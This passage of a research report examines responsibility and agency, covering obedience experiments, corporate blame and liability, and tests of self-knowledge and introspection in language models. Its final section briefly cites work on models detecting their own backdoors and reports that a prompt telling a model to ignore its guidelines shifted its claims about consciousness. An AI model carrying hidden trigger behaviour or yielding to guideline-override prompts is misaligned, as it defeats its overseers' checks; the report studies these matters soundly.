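Kokkinara and colleagues also measured sweating, which people can't easily fake. It increased about twice as much on the hill when participants saw the body from its own viewpoint. But the increase was unrelated to how strongly they felt that the body was theirs, so it is unclear what the increase reflects. Suggestion could also have played a part, since participants answered the same questions after both walks and may have guessed which was supposed to feel real. In later experiments with people who sat still, *Neuroendocrine Response and State Anxiety Due to Psychosocial Stress Decrease*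 reports only a weak illusion of agency, and *Repeated Exposure to Illusory Sense of Body Ownership and Agency* reports that older adults had the illusion to some extent.

The illusion is hard to explain with a common theory of agency, which holds that the brain predicts what its commands to the muscles will feel and look like, and that people feel in control when the prediction matches what happens. The seated participants apparently sent no commands to walk, so there should have been no prediction to match. Kokkinara and colleagues suggest that the sight of walking legs may have led the brain to prepare the next step. They also mention an experiment by Daniel Wegner in which people looked in a mirror and saw an experimenter's arms where their own should have been. People who heard an instruction before each movement felt some control over the movements.

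Hommel (2021), in *The Me-File*, argues that the brain needs no special mechanism to represent the self. People decide that a hand is theirs much as they decide that a tail belongs to a dog, because it is close to the rest of the body and moves with it. To judge whether they caused something, they also compare what they intended with what happened. Hommel points out that every control system, even central heating, has to make a comparison like this. If he is right, a machine could have much of the information behind a sense of agency without a pre-existing self. His theory leaves open whether having that information would feel like anything.

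### Harming someone on orders

Researchers can't always learn about people's sense of agency by asking them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that "Did you do that?" is a bizarre question when nobody else could have done it. People who have caused harm may also have reasons to understate their role. Many researchers therefore use a timing measure called intentional binding. When someone presses a key and a tone follows, the press and the tone usually seem closer together than they are. Researchers treat a shorter estimate of the delay as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

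Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, used this measure to study obedience. They paired women who didn't know each other and had them take turns as "agent" and "victim". On each trial, the agent pressed one of two keys. One key earned her five pence and, depending on the group, either took five pence from the victim or gave her a painful electric shock. The other key earned the agent nothing and did not harm the victim. A tone followed after 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 seconds, and the agent estimated the delay. For 60 trials she chose freely while the experimenter looked away. For the next 60 the experimenter stood beside her and told her which key to press.

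The first experiment included both groups. The second used only shocks and also recorded brain activity. Akyüz, Marien and colleagues later repeated the version with money in *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action* (2024).

| Experiment | People analysed | Average estimate, free choice | Average estimate, under orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caspar and colleagues, first | 58 | 370 ms | 437 ms |
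| Caspar and colleagues, second | 20 | 366 ms | 425 ms |
| Akyüz and colleagues | 42 | 348 ms | 370 ms |

The effects in the first two experiments were large, with partial eta squared values of 0.31 and 0.49. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.14 large. The size of the effect did not depend on whether a particular key press hurt anyone. Estimates under orders were about as long as when the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down on the key. The brain's early response to the tone was also weaker under orders than after a free choice.

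In the second experiment, agents also rated how responsible they felt. Their ratings averaged 87% when they chose freely, 35% when they followed orders and 18% when the experimenter pushed their finger. They felt about twice as responsible when they obeyed as when their finger was pushed, although their time estimates were about the same in both cases.

The original design had some weaknesses. The free trials always came first, the experimenter was in the room, and many agents had just been victims and may have wanted revenge. In the first experiment, women who had received more shocks gave more when they became agents. Akyüz and colleagues addressed these problems by running the experiment online with recorded orders, starting half the participants with the forced trials, and using a fake victim who never retaliated. The difference shrank from 67 milliseconds to 21 but didn't disappear.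 The researchers didn't check whether participants believed the victim was real, and anyone who didn't believe it had no harm to feel responsible for.

An order also adds an event before the key press, which might by itself distort people's sense of time. *Only giving orders* describes experiments that controlled for this and still found the effect. In the first experiment, people who gave the orders also had a weaker sense of agency, by this measure, than people who chose and acted for themselves, though this may have been because they weren't pressing a key. Few people would think an officer is less to blame for a massacre because he gave the order and didn't fire a gun.

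### What the timing measure tracks

The obedience results are evidence about the sense of agency only if binding measures that sense. Binding may instead occur because the brain perceives any two events that seem to have a common cause as closer together in time, whether or not anyone intended them. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) calls this causal binding.

Suzuki, Roseboom and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, tested this explanation in virtual reality. Participants either pressed a button themselves or kept still and watched a recording of a virtual hand pressing it. Binding was equally strong in both cases, although participants in a follow-up experiment said they felt more agency when they pressed the button themselves.

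In *Intentional binding*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) tried to repeat this result in three experiments with 26 people each. In all three, binding was stronger when participants acted. Their average estimates were 271, 315 and 378 milliseconds when they pressed the button, and 335, 351 and 410 when they watched. Wiesing and Zimmermann suspect that the earlier team's equipment tracked hands less precisely, but they didn't test this.

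In the same year, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared outcomes triggered by a voluntary movement, by a movement that someone else imposed on the participant, and by an event outside the participant's body. Both kinds of movement produced shorter estimates than the outside event, but estimates were no shorter for voluntary movements than for imposed ones. This is a problem for the obedience experiments, because the idea that people under orders feel passive depends on a difference between voluntary and passive movement.

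*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), a review of 75 published studies, supports a role for choice. It found stronger binding between an action and its outcome when the action was more voluntary, though binding also depended on factors such as the length of the delay and whether the outcome was pleasant. Fundação Bial's *Did you know that the control you feel influences your action?* (2025) reports that another review from the same year, covering 21 studies and more than a thousand people, also found effects of freedom of action and the kind of consequence.

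The larger review offers limited support for Caspar and colleagues' study because it covers experiments in which people read the time of an event from a rotating clock hand, while Caspar's participants estimated delays. Wiesing and Zimmermann cite a finding that people's results on the two tasks are uncorrelated, so the tasks may not measure the same thing.

*Attribution of Intentional Causation Influences the Perception of Observed Movements* reports that binding also occurs when people watch someone else move. *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency* found as much binding for the actions of a humanoid robot, iCub, as for participants' own, and concludes that people can have a sense of agency over a robot's actions. But participants would have known whether they or the robot had acted, so the binding may show only that they saw the robot's action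 as intentional.

Averages also hide large differences between people. In *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another showed at least one kind of binding in the wrong direction. Presumably these people still felt that their fingers were their own. The evidence suggests that free choice affects binding, but so do other things. A court could learn very little about a particular defendant from measuring binding.

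### Feeling like the author and being the author

Even a perfect measure of the sense of agency would not show who performed an action. Kokkinara's participants felt some authorship over steps they didn't take. Caspar's agents reported feeling less responsible under orders, although they pressed the keys themselves and knew which one caused harm.

Suppose a participant who was ordered to give shocks says afterwards that it hardly felt like her own doing. That may be true, but it is a weak excuse. She could still think "I am pressing the key that hurts her", which is the awareness that Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller require. If she is less to blame than someone who chose freely, it is more plausibly because she was under pressure or trusted the experimenter. The first condition, self-representation, is therefore most plausible if it requires that an agent know what it is doing. If it also required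 a normal feeling of agency, people who obeyed terrible orders would often have an excuse simply because obeying felt passive.

Caspar and colleagues say that their results do not justify the defence of "only obeying orders". Society can still expect people to resist, and the law could pay more attention to those who give the orders. Patrick Haggard, one of the researchers, said in Discover's *Milgram Revisited* that science can clarify how minds work but that society has to choose its rules.

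The feeling is still useful evidence in everyday life, because people who feel that they did something usually did. It works like memory, which people rightly trust until they have a reason not to. When a good recording contradicts someone's memory of a conversation, we believe the recording.

### What observers look for

In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner surveyed more than 2,000 people about the minds of characters such as a baby, a dog, an adult, a robot and God. Respondents compared the characters two at a time and judged, for example, which was better able to feel pain. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (2026) explains that the answers fell along two dimensions. One, which the researchers called "experience", covered capacities like pleasure, pain, hunger and fear. The other, which they called "agency", covered self-control, memory, moral reasoning and communication,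 so it refers to a set of abilities rather than the feeling of being in control.

Respondents thought that characters with more agency deserved more punishment for wrongdoing, and they were more reluctant to harm characters with more experience. These findings fit the common view that a newborn can be wronged but can't be to blame. At first sight, they also count against the third condition, felt experience.

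But the characters differed in many ways at once. An adult reasons better than a baby, remembers more, and can think about herself as herself, so the survey can't show which of these differences makes an adult a suitable target for blame. Memory and self-control have more to do with integration than with self-representation, but the researchers put them on the same scale as moral reasoning. The survey also gives little information about a being that reasons as well as an adult but feels nothing.

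Eddy Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall studied that case in 2020. They gave people descriptions of humanoid robots with varying characteristics and asked about free will and responsibility. They concluded that people connect both with the capacity for conscious feelings, especially emotions. Their explanation, which resembles the argument from mattering, is that people may think an agent can be free and responsible only if it cares about what happens, and that it can care only if it has feelings.

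The two findings are compatible. Someone could think that a baby isn't to blame because it can't reason, and that an intelligent robot isn't to blame because it can't care. That person would treat felt experience as necessary for blame but not sufficient. This would also explain why experience seems unimportant when people compare babies with adults, since both can feel.

A correlation between ascribing feelings and ascribing responsibility is harder to interpret. People who think of a robot as like a human may ascribe feelings, free will and responsibility to it without basing one on another. To test whether ascribing feelings affects ascribing responsibility, researchers have to change only what the description says about the robot's feelings, and check that readers believe it. Lush and colleagues told some of their students to expect the rubber hand illusion when the brushstrokes were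 out of sync, but could not show that this changed what the students expected. It may be just as hard to convince readers that a robot feels nothing, especially if it apologises in the story.

Such an experiment could use the improved pump program. Eight versions of a story would vary whether the program has a model of itself, whether its forecasts of danger reach the part that makes plans, and whether it feels anything. Each participant would read one version and say separately whether the program should have to explain the flood and whether it deserves blame for it. If people treat felt experience as necessary for blame, they should assign little blame in all four versions where the program feels nothing. They might still say it should have to explain the flood in some of those versions, which would support Shoemaker's distinction between answerability and accountability.

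### People who share control with a machine

How much people blame someone also depends on who else is involved. *Rethinking personhood and agency* discusses experiments in which people worked with AI systems. The more agency participants saw in the system, the less in control they felt, even when their actual control had not changed. People who see an AI system as an agent also tend to blame it for bad outcomes and to blame themselves less.

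Suppose the water company had an operator on duty with a button that could switch the pumps back on. If he thinks of the program as a colleague who made the decision, he may sincerely feel that the flood was not his doing. But the button would have worked whatever he thought of the program. His feeling is like that of Caspar's agents, and it doesn't determine how much of the blame is his.

His opinion of the program is also suspect, because he benefits if others share it. An outside observer has less reason to be biased, but may still see a mind where there isn't one. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of simple moving shapes, and many described what the shapes were trying to do. *Rethinking personhood and agency* describes a theory that people are more likely to see human qualities in a thing if they understand humans better than they understand it, if they want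 to predict or control it, or if they want company. Loneliness may therefore lead a user to see more of a mind in a chatbot, but it doesn't make the chatbot more to blame.

### How much ordinary judgements count

Surveys can't show whether a program has feelings or a model of itself. Even if 90% of people thought the pump program was in pain, that alone would give engineers no reason to look for the pain. Opinions are more relevant to what follows if a system has feelings, because philosophers rely on opinions of this kind too. The argument about Marta, who didn't know that she was the infected woman her neighbour meant, depends on readers agreeing that she isn't to blame. If half of them still blamed her after understanding the story, the argument would be weaker.

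Ordinary judgements may also matter more for some kinds of responsibility than for others. Accountability depends partly on what people can reasonably demand of one another, so their considered views about those demands presumably bear on it. But a majority can't make something accountable just by blaming it, any more than Gardner's legislature could make babies responsible by passing a law.

The wording of a survey can also affect what its answers mean. Hart's sea captain was responsible for the loss of his ship in several senses, including the causal sense in which a storm could have been responsible. A respondent who says an AI system was "responsible" for a flood may mean only that it caused the flood. She may also choose the system because the survey did not let her blame the company. Asking whether the system should explain itself, apologise or face a penalty would make the answers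 easier to interpret.

Suppose a careful experiment found that most people would blame the improved pump program if it had feelings, but not otherwise. A philosopher who thinks reasons-responsiveness is enough for blame could still reject this view, but would have to explain why people hold it. Perhaps people assume that an unfeeling program can't really give weight to a driver's life. Experimenters could test this by describing in more detail how the program makes decisions, and by showing people cases in which it accepts a higher bill to keep a road safe. If people still refused to blame it, that would be better evidence that felt experience matters to them in its own right.

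## Corporations: responsibility without a single mind

People already blame agents that they don't believe have feelings. After Volkswagen deliberately broke emissions laws, many people blamed the company itself, not only the engineers and managers involved. Philosophers call such a company a group agent, meaning an organised collective that forms and acts on its own judgements. Hardly anyone thinks Volkswagen has a single stream of experience, so if the company really was to blame, culpability does not require one.

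Blaming a company might only be a short way of blaming people in it. Anthony Quinton held that when we attribute an attitude to a group, we are always indirectly attributing it to its members. On his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means only that most workers are. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, allows that Quinton may be right about loose groups such as social classes, but argues that he is wrong about firms, courts and states. Part of List's case comes from a problem about voting.

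### Three directors and two premises

Suppose the water company's board is deciding whether to buy a backup pump for the underpass. Its three directors agree that the company should buy one if and only if the underpass could flood while drivers are in it and the pump would prevent this.

| | Could it flood with drivers inside? | Would a backup pump prevent this? | Should the company buy one? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
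| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director's views are consistent, the board votes by majority that there is a danger and that the pump would remove it, and then votes against buying the pump. This kind of inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. In List's own example, three judges have to decide whether a defendant broke a contract, which depends on three premises. Each judge rejects a different premise, so each premise has majority support, even though every judge thinks the defendant is not liable.

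The board could avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from them. It would then buy the pump, against the wishes of two of its three directors. In the contract case, the same procedure makes the court find the defendant liable even though none of its judges thinks he is.

Alternatively, the board could vote only on the conclusion and refuse the pump. But if the dead driver's family later asked why, the company would have trouble answering. Director B would say that the pump wouldn't have worked, and Director C would say that there was no danger, but a majority of the board rejects each of these reasons. A group that wants to be answerable for its decisions therefore has reason to let its votes on the reasons determine the decision, even when most members dislike the result.

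List and Philip Pettit, whose 2011 book *Group Agency* is the standard work on the subject, take this to show that a group can construct a point of view that belongs to none of its members. The group's view still depends on the members, since it would change if enough of them voted differently. But nobody can work out the group's view on a question just from the members' views on that question. The group's point of view is close to what Rovane calls a rational point of view.

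The dilemma doesn't show by itself that there is a further agent. A spreadsheet could combine the three directors' answers in the same way, and we wouldn't think it had an opinion about pumps. The board is different because people act on its conclusion and reason from it. Staff order the pump, and next year's board has to take account of the finding that the underpass is dangerous. List adds that social scientists need group agents in their explanations, as when economists explain what a firm does by its goals and its beliefs about the market. He admits that this is only a provisional reason to think that group agents are real.

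### When a group is fit to be blamed

Being an agent isn't enough for responsibility. List counts anything as an intentional agent if it represents how things are, has states that represent how it would like them to be, and acts on both, and he accepts that a thermostat qualifies. List and Pettit therefore set three further conditions, which Piovarchy (2023), in *Attributionist Group Agent Responsibility*, quotes before criticising them. In outline, a group agent is responsible if:

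1. it faces a choice in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong;
2. it has the understanding and the evidence it needs to make normative judgements about its options;
3. it has the control it needs to choose between them.

A well-organised company can apparently meet all three. Volkswagen could tell that higher emissions would harm people, and nobody forced it to break the law.

These conditions don't mention felt experience, so the corporate case is mainly evidence against that requirement. Companies are not a clear exception to the other two requirements this report has considered. A company needs a fair amount of integration to keep its judgements consistent, and it represents itself in its accounts, plans and policies. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, note that a company takes positions on its own commitments, abilities and relations with others,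 and they think this gives it "a recognizably first-personal perspective".

One reason for wanting to blame companies is that there may be nobody else to blame. In 1987 a car ferry, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company that ran it, but no individual's legal responsibility matched the scale of the disaster. This looks like a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone should answer although no one meets the conditions for blame.

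List warns that disliking such gaps is not an argument for blaming companies. If an unforeseeable crush of pedestrians injures several people, there may be no one to blame, and calling the crowd responsible would not help. The ferry company differs from the crowd because it had procedures for making decisions and could have decided differently. List thinks that if the company had been too badly organised to meet the conditions for responsibility, the state should never have let it run ferries. He suggests requiring powerful organisations to show that they are fit to be held responsible before they get a licence.

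He also denies that a company's blame must add up to the blame of its members, though members can still be to blame for what they knowingly did as managers, directors or founders. He compares members to the cerebellum, which contributes to everything a person does, although the person is the one who acts. But an employee, unlike a cerebellum, can refuse to take part, which weakens the comparison.

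### Whether a company has to feel guilty

In *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, Shoemaker (2019) thinks that corporate responsibility involves a paradox, because companies can do blameworthy things but lack the capacities that would make them fitting targets for angry blame. He argues that only someone who recognises several kinds of responsibility can resolve this. Amy Sepinwall's argument is simpler, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*. She argues that we can blame only those who can experience guilt, that guilt requires feelings, and that companies have none. She doesn't mean this to excuse corporate wrongdoing.

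Björnsson and Hess reply that a company can have a moral equivalent of guilt, a state that plays the same role as guilt does in a person. A person who feels guilt believes that she is to blame for something bad and keeps her attention on it. She regrets it, accepts harsh treatment, compensates her victims and tries to change.

Their example is Acme, an invented chemical manufacturer. A competitor accuses Acme of polluting a river. Acme investigates, and its board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. It then reprimands the managers who designed the production line, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and starts an expensive clean-up. Meanwhile, employees become more careful with chemicals and encourage each other to be careful, until caution is normal at Acme. All of this could happen even if every employee privately thought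 the accusation was false.

A cynic will say that Acme is only protecting its reputation. Björnsson and Hess answer that Acme may have a standing policy of apologising and paying whenever it finds itself responsible, without calculating what it would gain. The company may have adopted the policy for selfish reasons, but human guilt may also have evolved because it was useful. This answer is good but limited, and we could test it by looking at how a company handles harms that it discovers before anyone else and could easily hide.

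Björnsson and Hess's answer to Sepinwall's point about feelings is less convincing. They suggest that a company trying to change its values will run into its own old habits and commitments, and that this conflict can do as much as pain to satisfy the demand that wrongdoers suffer. But a new computer system also disrupts a company in ways it would rather avoid, and few victims would find that satisfying. Their better reply is that pain is unnecessary, because an agent that recognises its wrongs and is moved by them is already a proper target for indignation. They challenge their critics to say what the raw feeling would add.

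Some critics reject the comparison because they deny that companies have real intentions. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, considers Manuel Velasquez's version of this objection the strongest. Velasquez holds that only individual people have real intentions, because only they have conscious minds for intentions to exist in, and that companies have intentions only in an "as-if" sense. Björnsson and Hess could accept much of this, since they argue only that if a company can have the equivalent of beliefs and desires, it can have the equivalent of guilt. A reader who finds corporate guilt absurd can accept that conditional and conclude that companies are not agents at all.

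Another critic, Thompson, grants that companies can have beliefs about their own wrongdoing and can apologise. Piovarchy reports Thompson's objection that guilt involves caring about a person, while a group can only have attitudes towards propositions. On this view, the water company could judge that it had wronged the driver, but it couldn't care about him. One possible reply is that caring is a matter of what an agent notices and gives weight to, as when a firm buys safety equipment at the expense of its profits. Caring in this sense is much of what people want from an employer, though probably not what they want from a friend.

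Companies may also be conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if consciousness is purely physical, the United States is probably conscious. List (2018) tentatively disagrees in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, drawing on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how much information a system integrates as a whole. Much less information passes between colleagues than within each of their brains, so a company is a poor candidate for consciousness on this theory. List thinks that group agents probably feel nothing, but that some of them can still be responsible.

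### Blame without guilt

Piovarchy thinks the argument about guilt rests on a mistaken assumption about what blame requires. On his view, a group is to blame if its act expresses an objectionable judgement about what counts as a reason. The act is then attributable to the group, which is enough for blame, regardless of whether the group can feel guilt or whether it could have done otherwise.

He describes a company whose founding rules stop it from counting the environment as a reason against making money. It fells a rainforest, pollutes the groundwater and bribes officials. The company may have an excuse under List and Pettit's conditions, because it can't make the relevant judgement or choose the better option. But learning this would hardly make a villager whose water it has poisoned less angry. A second company poisons a river without knowing, or having any reason to suspect, that its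 waste is harmful. This company does have an excuse, because its act doesn't show that it thinks the villagers are unimportant.

Piovarchy adds that blame is a form of protest, which need not change or hurt its target. This explains why people blame foreign governments that will never hear about it. He also points out that anger at companies tends to fade when they apologise and repair the damage, and to grow when they don't. That is weaker evidence than he suggests, since people may be reacting to the executives who decide whether to apologise.

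The villager may also be angry at the founders, who wrote those rules, and Piovarchy agrees that they are to blame too. He also has to explain how the company differs from the water company's original pump program, which forecast the flood and gave it no weight. Perhaps the difference is that the company makes judgements about what counts as a reason, while the program's goal simply doesn't include drivers. But if a company's rules permanently prevent it from considering a question, it is hard to say whether the company has answered the question or never asked it.

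### How courts find a company's state of mind

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, so courts need a way to attribute one to a company. English courts long used the identification doctrine, under which a company was criminally liable only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" had committed the offence (HSF Kramer, *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*).

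The leading case is *Tesco v Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided in 1971. A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price. When the reduced packs ran out, an assistant put out full-price ones, and the manager failed to notice. The statute allowed Tesco a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault was another person's. The judges accepted the defence because the manager of one shop in a large chain was not part of the company's directing mind and so counted as another person.

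The identification doctrine treats the state of mind of one person at the top as the company's, rather than adding together those of several people. Critics object that this favours large companies, where the people at the top seldom know what is happening on the shop floor or the car deck. After the *Herald* sank, a manslaughter prosecution of the ferry company failed because no sufficiently senior person was individually guilty. The doctrine also fails to account for the discursive dilemma, which shows that a company's view may not be the view of any director.

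An American court did add together what different employees knew in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge along with work and should not escape liability by doing so.

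The usual objection to the collective knowledge doctrine is that a company can "know" something that nobody has worked out. Suppose one of the water company's engineers knows that the underpass depends on certain pumps, another knows that the program may switch off any pump when electricity is expensive, and a buyer knows that storms push the price up. None of them has spoken to the others. Adding up what they know gives the company knowledge of a deadly risk, even though nobody brought those facts together when making a decision. Under the doctrine, a company can therefore have knowledge without integration in the sense used here.

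The doctrine is easier to defend when the company could easily have made the connection and had a duty to try, as the bank did, but then the fault looks more like negligence than knowledge. Intent is even harder to establish this way, because combining the states of mind of three innocent employees doesn't produce a guilty purpose. The jury in the bank's case could infer a wilful violation from flagrant indifference to the reporting rules, which is at least an attitude that an organisation can have. In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to let collective knowledge prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims.

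Parliament has taken a different approach. From December 2023, a company could be guilty of an economic crime such as fraud if a senior manager committed it. The law firm Reed Smith reports that section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June 2026, extends this rule to every criminal offence, provided the manager was acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that whether someone is a senior manager depends on their function, not their title. The term is likely to include anyone who plays a significant role in decisions about how to run a substantial part of the organisation.

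This widens the range of people whose guilt counts as the company's, but it still doesn't combine what different people know. If the water company's head of operations knowingly falsified flood records, the company would probably be guilty too. If a dozen careful people each overlooked something, it would not be guilty under this rule. The rule can also blame a company too readily, since a manager may commit a crime that the company's policies forbid and that everyone else tried to prevent. Such a crime would be little evidence of the company's own values. The offence of corporate manslaughter, which Parliament created in 2007, is closer to List and Pettit's account because it depends on how an organisation managed its activities.

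### The people inside a company

Companies are good evidence that an agent can be to blame without a single stream of experience. They are much weaker evidence that an agent with no experience anywhere in it can be to blame, because a company's members are responsible people who can understand blame and respond to it.

Björnsson and Hess stress that Acme's employees need not believe that the company did anything wrong. But Acme relies on them to know how one ought to react after causing harm, and it can hire people who are especially good at understanding guilt and responsibility. The employees in the example still understand why poisoning a river is bad, even if they don't accept this particular accusation. If all of them were psychopaths, or Véliz's moral zombies, it would be less clear that Acme's apology came from anything like guilt. Björnsson and Hess accept that a company's guilt will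 normally be deeper when its members share it, but they think it can be strong enough without that.

Blame can also affect a corporation through its members. A letter from the driver's family would reach someone at the water company who could feel ashamed, argue for a change of policy, or resign in protest. A fine works partly because managers understand what it is for and can explain it to their staff.

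In *Group agency and artificial intelligence*, List stresses the similarities between companies and machines, and tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like companies, might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions. Both are non-human agents with goals, and either might have procedures for making normative judgements. But when a company's procedures don't settle a case, it can ask a person who knows what it is like to be hurt or cheated. The pump program can't do this on its own. If it referred hard cases to an engineer, it would be working as part of the water company, and the company would be the more obvious thing to blame.

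The contrast may become less sharp. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, predicts that group agents will include both humans and AI systems. If software gradually replaced everyone at the water company, the company might keep its policies, bank account and consistent judgements, but it would have no one to read the family's letter who knew what it was like to lose someone.

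## Tests of self-models in AI systems

The pump program is invented, so we can stipulate that it has no model of itself, but finding out whether a real AI system has one requires testing. Most recent tests use language models, which are hard to test because they produce fluent sentences about themselves whether or not those sentences depend on anything inside the model.

Ward's theory of AI personhood helps to sort the tests. It has three conditions: agency, theory of mind and self-awareness. A system has agency to the extent that it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and goals, and that it pursues coherent goals in many different settings. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. Language models sometimes beat people on psychologists' tests of it, but their results depend heavily on wording and training. Ward divides self-awareness into four abilities:

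1. knowing facts about oneself, such as one's own architecture;
2. knowing that certain facts apply to oneself, and acting accordingly;
3. learning about oneself from internal information, which he calls introspection;
4. evaluating one's own goals and changing them.

In 2025 he knew of no tests of the fourth ability. The second ability is the one Perry lacked in the supermarket. A system might know that assistants of a certain type should send regular updates, but send none because it doesn't know that it is one of them. If it does send them, its information about such assistants is guiding its own behaviour, which on Perry's account is most of what a *de se* thought does. Asking a model which model it is shows less, because it may have learned the answer as just another fact, much as a small child can recite her address without being able to find her way home.

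### Where the "I" comes from

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asks when a model's statement about itself is evidence that the statement is true. She sets two conditions. The word "I" must refer to the system that produces the statement, and the state being reported must help produce the statement. A recording of someone saying "it's raining" fails the second condition, even if it is raining when somebody plays it.

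Šekrst tested two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2, because their developers have published versions from many stages of training. The OLMo 2 models started as base models, which have only learned to predict text. Their developers then trained them on example dialogues, and then on pairs of answers so that they became more likely to produce the preferred kind.

The base models mostly failed to refer to themselves. Of the 42,500 continuations one Pythia model wrote, 62 described the speaker as an AI in the first person, and Šekrst judged all 62 to be accidents. The model usually wrote as a human, such as someone discussing meditation. OLMo's base model spoke as an AI more often, but it had learned to write about machines that talk about themselves, and 74% of its statements as an AI came when the prompt asked for a story about a chatbot.

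The finished OLMo assistant did speak as an AI by default, but its description of itself depended on the prompt.

| Prompt (25 tries each) | Denied being conscious | Claimed to be conscious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Are you conscious?" | 23 | 2 |
| The same question, with a one-word answer and no hedging | 15 | 9 |
| An instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly | 6 | 19 |

When Šekrst asked for a diary entry "as yourself", 24 of the 25 entries described a human day, with birdsong or a jog through a park. In a larger set of questions about inner life, the assistant denied having one in 59% of its answers, and in 92% when the prompt began by telling it that it had none. It mostly stopped talking as an AI when she removed the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak.

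Šekrst also traced where the denials came from. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's training text, but it occurs about 2,700 times per billion tokens in OLMo's example dialogues. Developers chose those dialogues, so a denial in this form is evidence about their choices. Šekrst draws the same conclusion about claims to be conscious, so neither side of the argument about felt experience can cite what models say about their own consciousness as evidence.

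The largest model she tested had 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and the leading models are far bigger. She claims only that the finished assistant's answers follow the framing, not that its "I" fails to refer. This dependence on framing matters less for blame than it might seem, since a man can contradict himself about whether he is in love and still know that he is the one who parked on the pavement. A better test for blame would ask a system about something it had done and vary the framing in the same way.

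Larger models are more fluent, so their accounts of themselves are harder to judge. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and six others how they reason about ethics. The answers were learned and cautious, and a conversational persona had strongly shaped them. Neuman and colleagues note that there is no settled way to tell whether such an account is a description of the model's computation, a later rationalisation of it or role-play.

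### Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

A model's predictions about its own behaviour are relatively easy to check. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues asked a model what it would do in hypothetical situations, then compared its predictions with those of a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better, so it apparently had information about itself that the second hadn't learned from its behaviour. But Binder and colleagues had trained it to make these predictions. It also did badly at predicting long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't carry over to related tasks like coordinating with copies of itself.

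*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) presents a set of tests designed to rule out answers that an outside observer could guess. It finds that leading models have privileged access to how they would respond, and that this ability can arise without special training. However, success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another.

A model could pass a test of self-prediction by simulating its own answer. A woman asked what she would order at a restaurant may do much the same, by imagining the menu and noticing what appeals to her. This is a way of getting information about oneself, and it meets the definition of a self-model if the system then uses the prediction. But a weather service could predict its own computer failures without feeling anything, so passing the test shows that a system has access to information about itself, not whether it experiences anything.

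Ward describes work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to make risky decisions using examples that never mentioned risk-taking. When asked, the models could describe this tendency. They could also sometimes identify whether they had a backdoor, even when its trigger was absent. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

Plunkett and colleagues trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making decisions, so that the models could not guess the weights from what people usually write about such decisions. The models reported the weights accurately. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the reports may still come from stored knowledge about the trained habit rather than from observing the decision as it happens.

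Stored knowledge would often be enough for blame, as it may be when someone takes a drug knowing that it makes him violent. If a system can report that it tends to underestimate floods, it has information it could use to correct for this. Few of these tests check whether the system does use it.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue that a model explaining how it produced a piece of creative writing is not introspecting. They do count it as a minimal case of introspection, presumably without any conscious experience, when a model correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are.

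### Planting a thought

The most direct tests change something inside the model and check whether its reports change too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Claude models from Anthropic, the AI company where he works. A model processes text as numerical activity across many layers. Lindsey recorded the activity that a word such as "bread" produces, subtracted the average for other words, and treated the remainder as the pattern for bread. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added a pattern to its activity on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

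At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the added pattern and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials, where the researcher added no pattern, the publicly released models gave no false alarms. The patterns didn't make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Šekrst accepts this as a narrow and unreliable example of what her second condition requires, since the report depends on a state that the researcher identified independently.

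Macar and colleagues studied open models in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), and *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) extends the test to models that also process images.

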